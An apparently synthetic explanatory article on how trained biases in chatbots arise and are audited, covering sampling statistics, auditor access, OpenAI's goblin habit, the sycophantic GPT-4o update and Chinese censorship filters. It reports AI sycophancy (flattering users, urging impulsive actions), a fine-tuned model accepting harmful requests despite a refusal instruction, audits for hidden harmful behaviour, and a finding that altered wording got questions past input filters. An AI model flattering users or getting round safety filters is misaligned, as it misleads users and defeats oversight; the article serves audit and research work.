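# Trained biases in language model outputs and how they can be audited

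## How a trained bias differs from a written rule, and why samples hide it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are programs that continue text one small piece at a time. Their answers can be biased. For example, a chatbot may recommend one brand more often than its rivals, or describe applicants from one group more warmly than equally qualified applicants from another. Sometimes the bias comes from a rule that somebody wrote. In other cases no such rule exists, and the bias comes from training, the process that sets a model's behaviour from examples and scores. A *trained bias* is a systematic shift in the probabilities of a model's answers, relative to a stated reference, that comes from training and that nobody wrote down as a rule.

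Anyone who finds a written rule can read it, but a trained bias is a slight change in the odds that a model will give certain answers. Each answer may look ordinary, which makes the bias hard to audit.

### From a prompt to a reply

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

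P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that controls how random the choice is. If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 1, and 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 0.5. The model is the same in both cases, but at the lower temperature the third token rarely appears in the replies.

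The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on all the text before it. The output distribution consists of all the possible replies to a prompt and their probabilities, and each reply is one draw from it. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply as one path through many alternatives and warns that biased associations often sit in low-probability branches, where a reader of single outputs will miss them. The paper's software merges hundreds of sampled continuations into a tree. An analyst can then compare the tree for "Luca decided to work as" and similar sentences with men's names to the tree for women's names.

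Training determines the logits a model produces. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and at each position the training algorithm raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers the logits of the others. If that text mostly refers to nurses as "she", the model will give "she" a high probability after a sentence about a nurse, even if no one intended it to. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as model conversations composed by human writers. It uses much the same algorithm, but the weights it adjusts (the learned numbers inside the model) are used for every prompt, not only prompts like those in the new data. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that fine-tuning in one domain can alter a model's completions in others.

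Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The model generates answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case the result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reward model scores answers 0.04 higher when they mention a certain brand. Training then multiplies the odds of such answers by exp(0.4), or about 1.49, so a brand that appeared in 1% of answers now appears in about 1.5%. The extra 0.04 might have come from a faint preference for a familiar name among the human raters whose judgements were used to train the reward model. Nobody decided to promote the brand, and no document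 at the company mentions it.

### Filter, system prompt and training

A company can shape its chatbot's answers by putting a filter outside the model, writing instructions into the system prompt, or training the model.

A filter is a separate program that inspects the user's message or the model's reply and blocks or replaces it. The simplest kind checks for words on a forbidden list. An engineer with access can read the list, and there are no borderline cases, because a message either contains a listed word or does not. Some Chinese chatbot services use this kind of filter. Users can often recognize a filter by a stock refusal or an answer that disappears halfway through. Some filters are trained classifiers with a cut-off score, and in those only the cut-off is explicit.

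A system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation, has features of both a written rule and a trained bias. It is explicit, it has an author and a date, and the operator can delete it in a minute. But how faithfully the model follows it depends on the model's training. An instruction not to mention goblins, like one OpenAI once wrote, makes mentions of goblins much less likely but not impossible, and it may also affect related subjects that it doesn't name. System prompts can also change overnight. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

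A trained bias can't be deleted the way a written rule can, because it is spread across a very large number of weights, each of which also affects other outputs. Even the developer's own engineers cannot identify the bias by reading the weights. Its strength may vary with how a question is phrased, and it may appear only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called a trigger.

| | Filter outside the model | System prompt | Training |
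|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Separate code or word list | Text in front of the conversation | The model's weights |
| Who can read it | The operator's engineers | The operator, and users if it publishes or leaks the text | Nobody directly |
| Edges | Sharp for a word list, a cut-off score for a classifier | Explicit in wording, blurred in execution | Gradual, sometimes tied to a trigger |
| What it leaves in the output | Stock refusals, missing or cut answers | Consistent habits, with lapses | Altered frequencies over many replies |

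A trained bias and a written rule can be hard to tell apart from outside the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only prompts and replies cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning and system prompt edits together as changes that may be made to a model between uses. A user would notice at most that the answers had changed.

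Asking the chatbot for its reasons is not enough to identify the source of a bias either. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to match the process that led to them. If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can do a better test by running the model on another computer with no filter and an empty system prompt. A bias that remains must come from training, while one that disappears was at least partly caused by the instructions or the filter.

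### Biased compared with what?

The definition of a trained bias mentions a reference, and the choice of reference decides a good deal. In symbols, for a prompt x and a kind of answer A,

shift = P(A | x) in the model − P(A | x) in the reference

The size and direction of a measured bias depend on the baseline, as the nurse example shows with some invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot writes short stories about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 88% of them. That is seven points below the 95% for the base model that the developer fine-tuned to make the chatbot, and eight points above the 80% average for rival chatbots. It matches the share of nurses who are women in the country where most of the users live, but is 38 points above the 50% required by a norm that fiction should cast the sexes equally.

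The right reference for measuring bias depends on what the auditor wants to know. Comparing a model with its base model shows what fine-tuning added, but misses anything that came from pretraining. Comparing it with other companies' models shows what is peculiar to it, but misses whatever the models all share, which is probably a lot because they learn from much the same text. To use population figures, the auditor has to choose a population and a year, and decide whether a story should match the labour market at all. If the reference is a norm, the auditor has to argue for it, because no measurement can supply it.

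Many audits avoid having to choose a reference by using a paired test, in which two prompts are identical except for one feature, such as the name on a CV. The model's answer to one prompt is the reference for its answer to the other. The test is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it misses some biases. A model passes if it overrates every applicant by the same amount, or if it treats the two tested groups alike but treats a third, untested group badly.

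An auditor also needs to define what counts as answer A. Pelossi and colleagues describe surface form competition, in which a model divides its probability among several wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC". An auditor who counts only one wording may record a shift when the model has only changed its vocabulary. The wording of the prompt can also mislead, because a fixed template sometimes brings out a model's grammatical habits instead of its associations. An audit should therefore vary its questions and group the answers by meaning.

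### How many replies an audit needs

The brand whose share of answers rose from 1% to 1.5% gains 5,000 mentions in every million relevant answers. How many replies would an auditor need to sample from the model before and after the change to detect it?

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of replies needed on each side:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

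The rates are p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.015. With z₁ = 1.96, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed (the significance level). With z₂ = 0.84, it catches a real change of this size 80% of the time (the power). The test therefore needs about 7,700 replies per arm, or more than 15,000 in all.

With 1,000 replies on each side, an auditor would expect about 10 mentions before the change and 15 after it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A test of that size would miss the shift about five times in six. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so small shifts take many more replies to detect than large ones. A rise from 1% to 2% needs only about 2,300 replies on each side. The formula also assumes that replies are independent. Fifty answers to one question carry less information about a model's general habits than single answers to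 fifty questions, so real audits tend to need more replies than the formula gives.

An auditor may instead look for a behaviour that should never occur, and find no instances. If the behaviour has rate p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After a thousand clean replies, the auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but a rate just under that would still produce nearly 3,000 occurrences in a million replies.

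A trigger makes matters much worse. Suppose the bias appears only when the prompt contains a feature that occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts. The chance that 1,000 random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An auditor needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and a single triggered reply proves little. If the bias under the trigger is again a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the auditor needs 7,700 triggered replies per arm, and collecting that many would take about 77 million random prompts. An auditor who guesses the trigger can instead write 7,700 prompts that contain it.

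*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* gives small-scale evidence for this. One team trained pairs of similar models, one on harmless data alone and the other on data that included a hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team tried to identify the compromised model. When the second team received hints, its attack methods succeeded every time on convolutional networks, an older type of neural network common in image recognition. Few of these methods worked on language models, and effective audits of those models required some hint about the behaviour.

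An auditor without a hint will naturally test many guesses, but more tests produce more false alarms. Checking 1,000 brands, groups and topics at the 5% level will produce about 50 false alarms even if the model has no bias. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Each comparison must then pass at 0.005% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole batch at or below 5%. This stricter level requires larger samples. The value 1.96 in the formula becomes about 4.06, and the requirement for the brand example rises from 7,700 to roughly 23,700 replies per arm, for each of the thousand comparisons.

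Auditors who can accept a few false findings often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the m results from the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance alone) to the largest, find the last position k at which the p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and report every result up to that position. On average, no more than 5% of the reported results will be false, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways. Alternatively, auditors can treat the 50 or so alarms as provisional and test them again on fresh replies. It would be misleading to run a thousand comparisons and publish the five most striking as though no others had been run.

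### What log-probabilities add

All these numbers follow from estimating a probability by counting replies, but some providers let users read the probability directly. They return each token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, usually along with those of a few of the most likely alternatives. If the whole brand shift is in one token, such as the first word of the answer, that token's log-probability rises from ln 0.01 = −4.61 to ln 0.015 = −4.20. A user can then detect the shift with one query before the change and one after, instead of 15,000 replies.

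In practice, a single query may not be enough, because identical requests can return slightly different log-probabilities when they run on different processors or share a processor with different traffic. Chauvin and colleagues therefore sent the one-letter prompt "x" ten times to each of two versions of a model. For each version, they averaged the log-probability of each possible first token, then took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then repeatedly shuffled the twenty readings into two random groups to see how often chance alone produced a difference at least that large.

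A test of the log-probability method used 290 versions of five small open models, altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models, the method scored 0.915, while a method that compares the text of 50-token replies scored 0.670. The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the text comparison. Every method had difficulty detecting a lighter form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less.

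This is a strong result, but it is about detecting change, which is narrower than detecting bias. The test can show that a model has changed since last week but not in which direction, and new hardware can trigger it as well as new training. It misses a bias that the model has had from the start. To measure a particular bias, the auditor must already know which token to watch and must query a prompt where the bias would show. The token must also be on the list that the provider returns, which typically has between 5 and 20 entries. Many biases involve more than one token. Warmth towards an applicant may be spread across a hundred words, any of which could have been different.

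### What auditors may see

The methods an auditor can use therefore depend on access. With only the replies, an auditor can count outputs and run paired tests. With log-probabilities, the auditor can read some probabilities directly instead of estimating them by counting. With the weights, the auditor can remove the filter and the system prompt, inspect the model's internal activity while it answers, or fine-tune it to see what behavior emerges. Access to the base model lets the auditor separate what fine-tuning added from what was there before. The training data, including the ratings used to train the reward model, may show where a bias came from.

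In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than a model's replies. Security researchers call work with only prompts and replies *black-box*, and work with weights and internal activity *white-box*. Casper and colleagues added *outside-the-box* access, which covers data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. As far as was publicly known at the time, all external audits of the leading proprietary models had been black-box.

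Some of the paper's arguments concern the number of possible prompts, but one bears directly on trained bias. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct only the answers to those. The paper's example is a model that flatters its users' politics. An auditor limited to the model's replies can show only that this did not happen in the conversations collected. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can check whether it contains any information about whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can recover this information, there is much better reason to believe that the flattery will not occur. The paper conceded that the tools for reading internal activity were imperfect.

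The same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum necessary for an audit. Its best point is that replies come from the system people use, with its filter and instructions in place, whereas examining the weights alone may describe something no customer uses. The two positions are compatible, because several thousand replies may be the most convincing evidence of a bias the auditor can already name, while the case for examining weights is strongest when nobody knows what to ask.

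Developers have had reasons to refuse auditors this access. Casper and colleagues list the fear that trade secrets or the model itself might leak, and the fear that an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, damaging the developer's reputation and possibly creating legal liability. They thought the risk of leaks could be managed with interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and contracts like those that bind financial auditors. Log-probabilities also carry some risk, since researchers have used them to work out parts of a proprietary model's architecture.

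By 2026 outside evaluators had gained some kinds of access to models but not others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) surveyed what developers had given them. It found cases where evaluators had received log-probabilities or fine-tuned a model on their own data, but no white-box evaluation of a closed model by outsiders. It also found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than broad outlines, such as the topics it included or excluded. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access and treats 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations, while evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The survey concerns dangerous capabilities, but it also notes that biases hidden in a model's internal representations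 are very hard to detect from replies, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

People without an agreement get less access. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried the models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. Providers can withdraw or restrict the feature at any time. If a model's weights are published, outsiders can compute the log-probabilities themselves, and they can make the comparison with the base model if the developer has released that too.

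The largest change of 2026 is that some evaluators now work inside the companies. In September, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) reported in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluations still consisted of testing a version of the model through an interface. The exceptions were short. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had spent three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and a team from METR and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI after a security incident. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun receiving "employee-like" access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

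Auditors may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it covered the pace of research rather than bias. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

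OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can spend six weeks using a handful of models, reading their unedited reasoning, and reviewing selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Transluce writes that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

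Transluce's assignment covers tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task). Those tests would probably reveal a slight preference for a brand or political party only by accident. In most cases, anyone looking for such a preference still has to start from the model's replies.

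## OpenAI's goblins and the flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins so often, using its production traffic, reward scores and training data, which outside auditors rarely see. A year before it published its findings, it had released and then withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI traced both habits to rewards used in training, although nobody had written a rule asking for either. The goblins were easier to investigate because a program can count how often a word appears.

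### Counting goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

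A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, but few users would notice if the word was rare to begin with. If goblins originally appeared in one reply in 10,000, an auditor would need about 96,000 replies from before the launch and as many from after it to detect the rise, by the formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting a 52% rise from the same starting point would take about 730,000 replies from each period. OpenAI had far more than that in its ordinary traffic.

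OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. The complaints returned in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, and Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reported that some users found "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI broke down its traffic by personality, a setting that let users choose a style for ChatGPT. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

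Those two shares are enough to compare the rates:

Nerdy replies: 66.7% / 2.5% ≈ 26.7 times the average rate

All other replies: 33.3% / 97.5% ≈ 0.34 times the average rate

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy reply was therefore about 78 times as likely as another reply to mention goblins, assuming that replies mentioning them did so about equally often in both groups. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the ratio alone does not show that training was responsible. The Nerdy prompt encourages whimsy, which could lead to more goblins even if the model had not been trained to favor them, and people who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

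### The reward behind the habit

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare answers that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half.

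Comparing answers to the same task removes the effect of topic but not of style. An answer with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. The scores may have gone up because of the goblins or because of the jokes around them, but either way the algorithm made answers with goblins more likely.

The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the score advantage was. A small advantage can be enough to make an answer much more common. In the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight β, a score advantage equal to β multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7, which is close to the rise in goblins after GPT-5.1. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 would have that effect.

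### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers written without that prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

This can happen because the weights that the algorithm adjusts to make a Nerdy answer more likely also produce every other answer. Suppose that training raises the logit of "goblin" by the same amount wherever a playful metaphor might fit. Because the word is rare, its probability is multiplied by about the same factor in each of these contexts. Mentions might go from 1% to 3% of replies with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. They triple in both groups, but the ratio between the groups stays at 100 to 1,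 so goblins look just as concentrated in replies with the prompt as before.

Reusing the model's answers made the problem worse. Developers often collect answers that a model generated in reinforcement learning and use them as examples for fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the word "goblin", so the next set of answers mentions them more often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

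OpenAI concluded that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training. The evidence is good, but the company did not describe the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how such habits spread, inspired partly by OpenAI's case. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always mentioned a goblin. They trained each version with a different fixed system prompt, then measured how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. But when the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the goblins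 appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

That seems to contradict OpenAI's account, but another experiment may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then on more goblin answers with a specific one. The model then mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under that prompt and 68.0% under others. Without the first stage, the figures were 63.8% and 0.4%. Reusing goblin answers as general training data may therefore have spread the habit more than the reward did by itself. The comparison is loose because these were small models trained on examples instead of rewards. Even 0.4% could also be many times the rate before training, and OpenAI measured that kind of relative rise.

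To predict how far a habit would spread, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each training prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of habit, the more the two differed, the more the habit was confined to its training prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers also limited the spread of goblins by penalising any change in how the model answered without a system prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, this cut Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

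### A written ban on a trained habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex.

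The company responded by adding a line to the model's instructions in Codex. The line, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, tells the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. It appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

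In Codex, training had raised the probability of "goblin", and a written instruction lowered it again for as long as the instruction stayed in the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who wanted the creatures back. The habit itself was in the weights, which a command like this can't change. Arena, a service on which people compare chatbots, ran GPT-5.5 with no instruction about creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's staff, who plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and similar words across successive GPT models and confirmed the trend.

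Zhao and colleagues measured how far a written rule can suppress a more serious trained habit, accepting harmful requests. They trained Qwen3-4B until it accepted all such requests when it had no system prompt. When the system prompt included an instruction to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

The Codex prompt may have had side effects too. In a small test in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, GPT-5.5 gave one-word answers calling goblins "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. Because that prompt is long, the test can't show whether the ban on goblins caused the change.

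### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

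Even people inside OpenAI did not immediately know whether a written instruction or training had caused the flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. OpenAI had removed a line about matching "the user's vibe" and added an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company later confirmed that the old line was not the cause and that the new one was a temporary measure.

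OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

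To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.02 lower than a frank one, and the new reward scores it 0.05 higher. The flattering answer then has a net advantage of 0.03, even though the primary reward still favours the frank one. With β at 0.1, training on the primary reward alone multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. Adding the new reward raises that factor to exp(0.3), or about 1.35.

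Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked. If users enjoy flattery, it will improve both the test results and the reward.

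Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning, citing three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI followed encouraging numbers despite the misgivings of its own experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

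In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that the company had not run the right tests. Such tests were already possible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI promised to add its own sycophancy evaluation to the release process and to let personality or reliability problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and said it would announce even subtle updates.

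The late-March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was also too sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. An auditor who used that version as the reference for HH would have measured only the flattery that the April update added.

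### Measuring something with no keyword

Once somebody at OpenAI thought of goblins, the company could look for the problem mostly by searching its traffic for the word. It still had to read some of the results, because some mentions of creatures, such as frogs, were legitimate. Flattery can't be identified by a word search alone, because "great idea" may be flattery or a fair assessment, depending on whether the idea is good.

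An auditor can avoid this problem by asking questions with a known answer. Zhao and colleagues used one test in which the user proposes a wrong greatest common divisor for two numbers, and they counted how often the model confirmed it. The test is easy to score, but a model that corrects bad arithmetic might still encourage a user to quit a job in anger.

In open-ended conversations, someone has to decide how much agreement is too much. While developing GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and rewarded the less sycophantic ones in training. It chose further training because changing the system prompt, though easy, has less effect on answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy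 was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

These are large improvements, but they depend on how OpenAI defined and scored sycophancy. If the scoring method did not count some kinds of flattery, training would not have discouraged them and a test using the same method would have missed them. Later in 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to users in distress and created new sets of test conversations.

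Outsiders could have found part of the goblin problem, because anyone could select the Nerdy personality until March 2026. If other replies mentioned goblins once in 10,000, a rate 78 times higher would mean about one mention in every 130 Nerdy replies. An auditor who collected 400 Nerdy replies would then have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. But the auditor would have needed a reason to try the Nerdy personality and to look for the word "goblin".

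The cause of the habit was hard to guess even after the habit became public. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an hour of outside testing on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, shortly before OpenAI published its explanation. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When the tester asked the models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, only 2 of 50 replies without a system prompt mentioned goblins. The tester took these results as evidence against a training reward and leaned towards the idea that coding personas brought the goblins out. But OpenAI investigated the habit of putting goblins into metaphors in ordinary answers, which is different from naming a goblin when asked for a creature.

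Arena could see from its own traffic that models were mentioning goblins more often, but not why. OpenAI could check which personality each user had selected, follow the word through successive training stages, search the fine-tuning data and look up the scores each reward had given. For GPT-4o, OpenAI also knew that it had just added a reward based on users' ratings, which outsiders learned only when the company published its post-mortem.

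## Filters and trained answers in Chinese chatbots

OpenAI wrote its ban on goblins because training had made them too common, but in Chinese chatbots, written rules and trained habits usually push in the same direction, and they affect the same political subjects. If a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, a filter may block the question, the model may refuse to answer, or the model may repeat the government's account. An auditor often needs more than the text on the screen to tell which of these happened.

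*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, summarises the legal duties of the companies that run these chatbots. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that may harm national security or that other laws prohibit. Under separate rules on synthetic content, companies must label what their AI generates and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing must cover security monitoring and emergency plans. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two sites to stop offering generative AI because they had not met the legal requirements.

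These rules are explicit but broad, and they apply to companies. Each company has to work out which answers would break the rules and how to prevent them. If it prevents them by training the model, the result is still a trained bias, because the rules don't specify how the model will answer a particular question.

### Where the filters act

Ablove and colleagues studied the filters by typing 80 politically sensitive questions into five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and ran the whole set five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers. This traffic includes error codes and text that users never see.

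All five services blocked some questions as soon as users submitted them. All five also had output filters, which check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The chatbots could search the web before answering, and Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes blocked a question after the search results came back.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Stage with the most blocks |
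|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

If the input filter of DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question once, it did so in all five runs. The filters seemed to react to wording rather than meaning, as a list of forbidden words would. DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Every question that an input filter blocked contained a term, or a combination of terms, that triggered the filter by itself, and small changes to those terms got every question through.

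The output filters looked much less regular. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, it did so in all five runs in only 29, or 8%. But a filter can follow a strict rule and still produce this pattern, because the model's answers vary. Suppose a filter stops every answer that names Xi Jinping, and the model names him in 60% of its answers to a certain question. The chance that the filter stops all five answers is then

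0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

The real questions surely differed in how often they led to a forbidden name, so the match with the observed 8% is partly luck. Still, an auditor who sees a block only some of the time should not conclude that it came from training.

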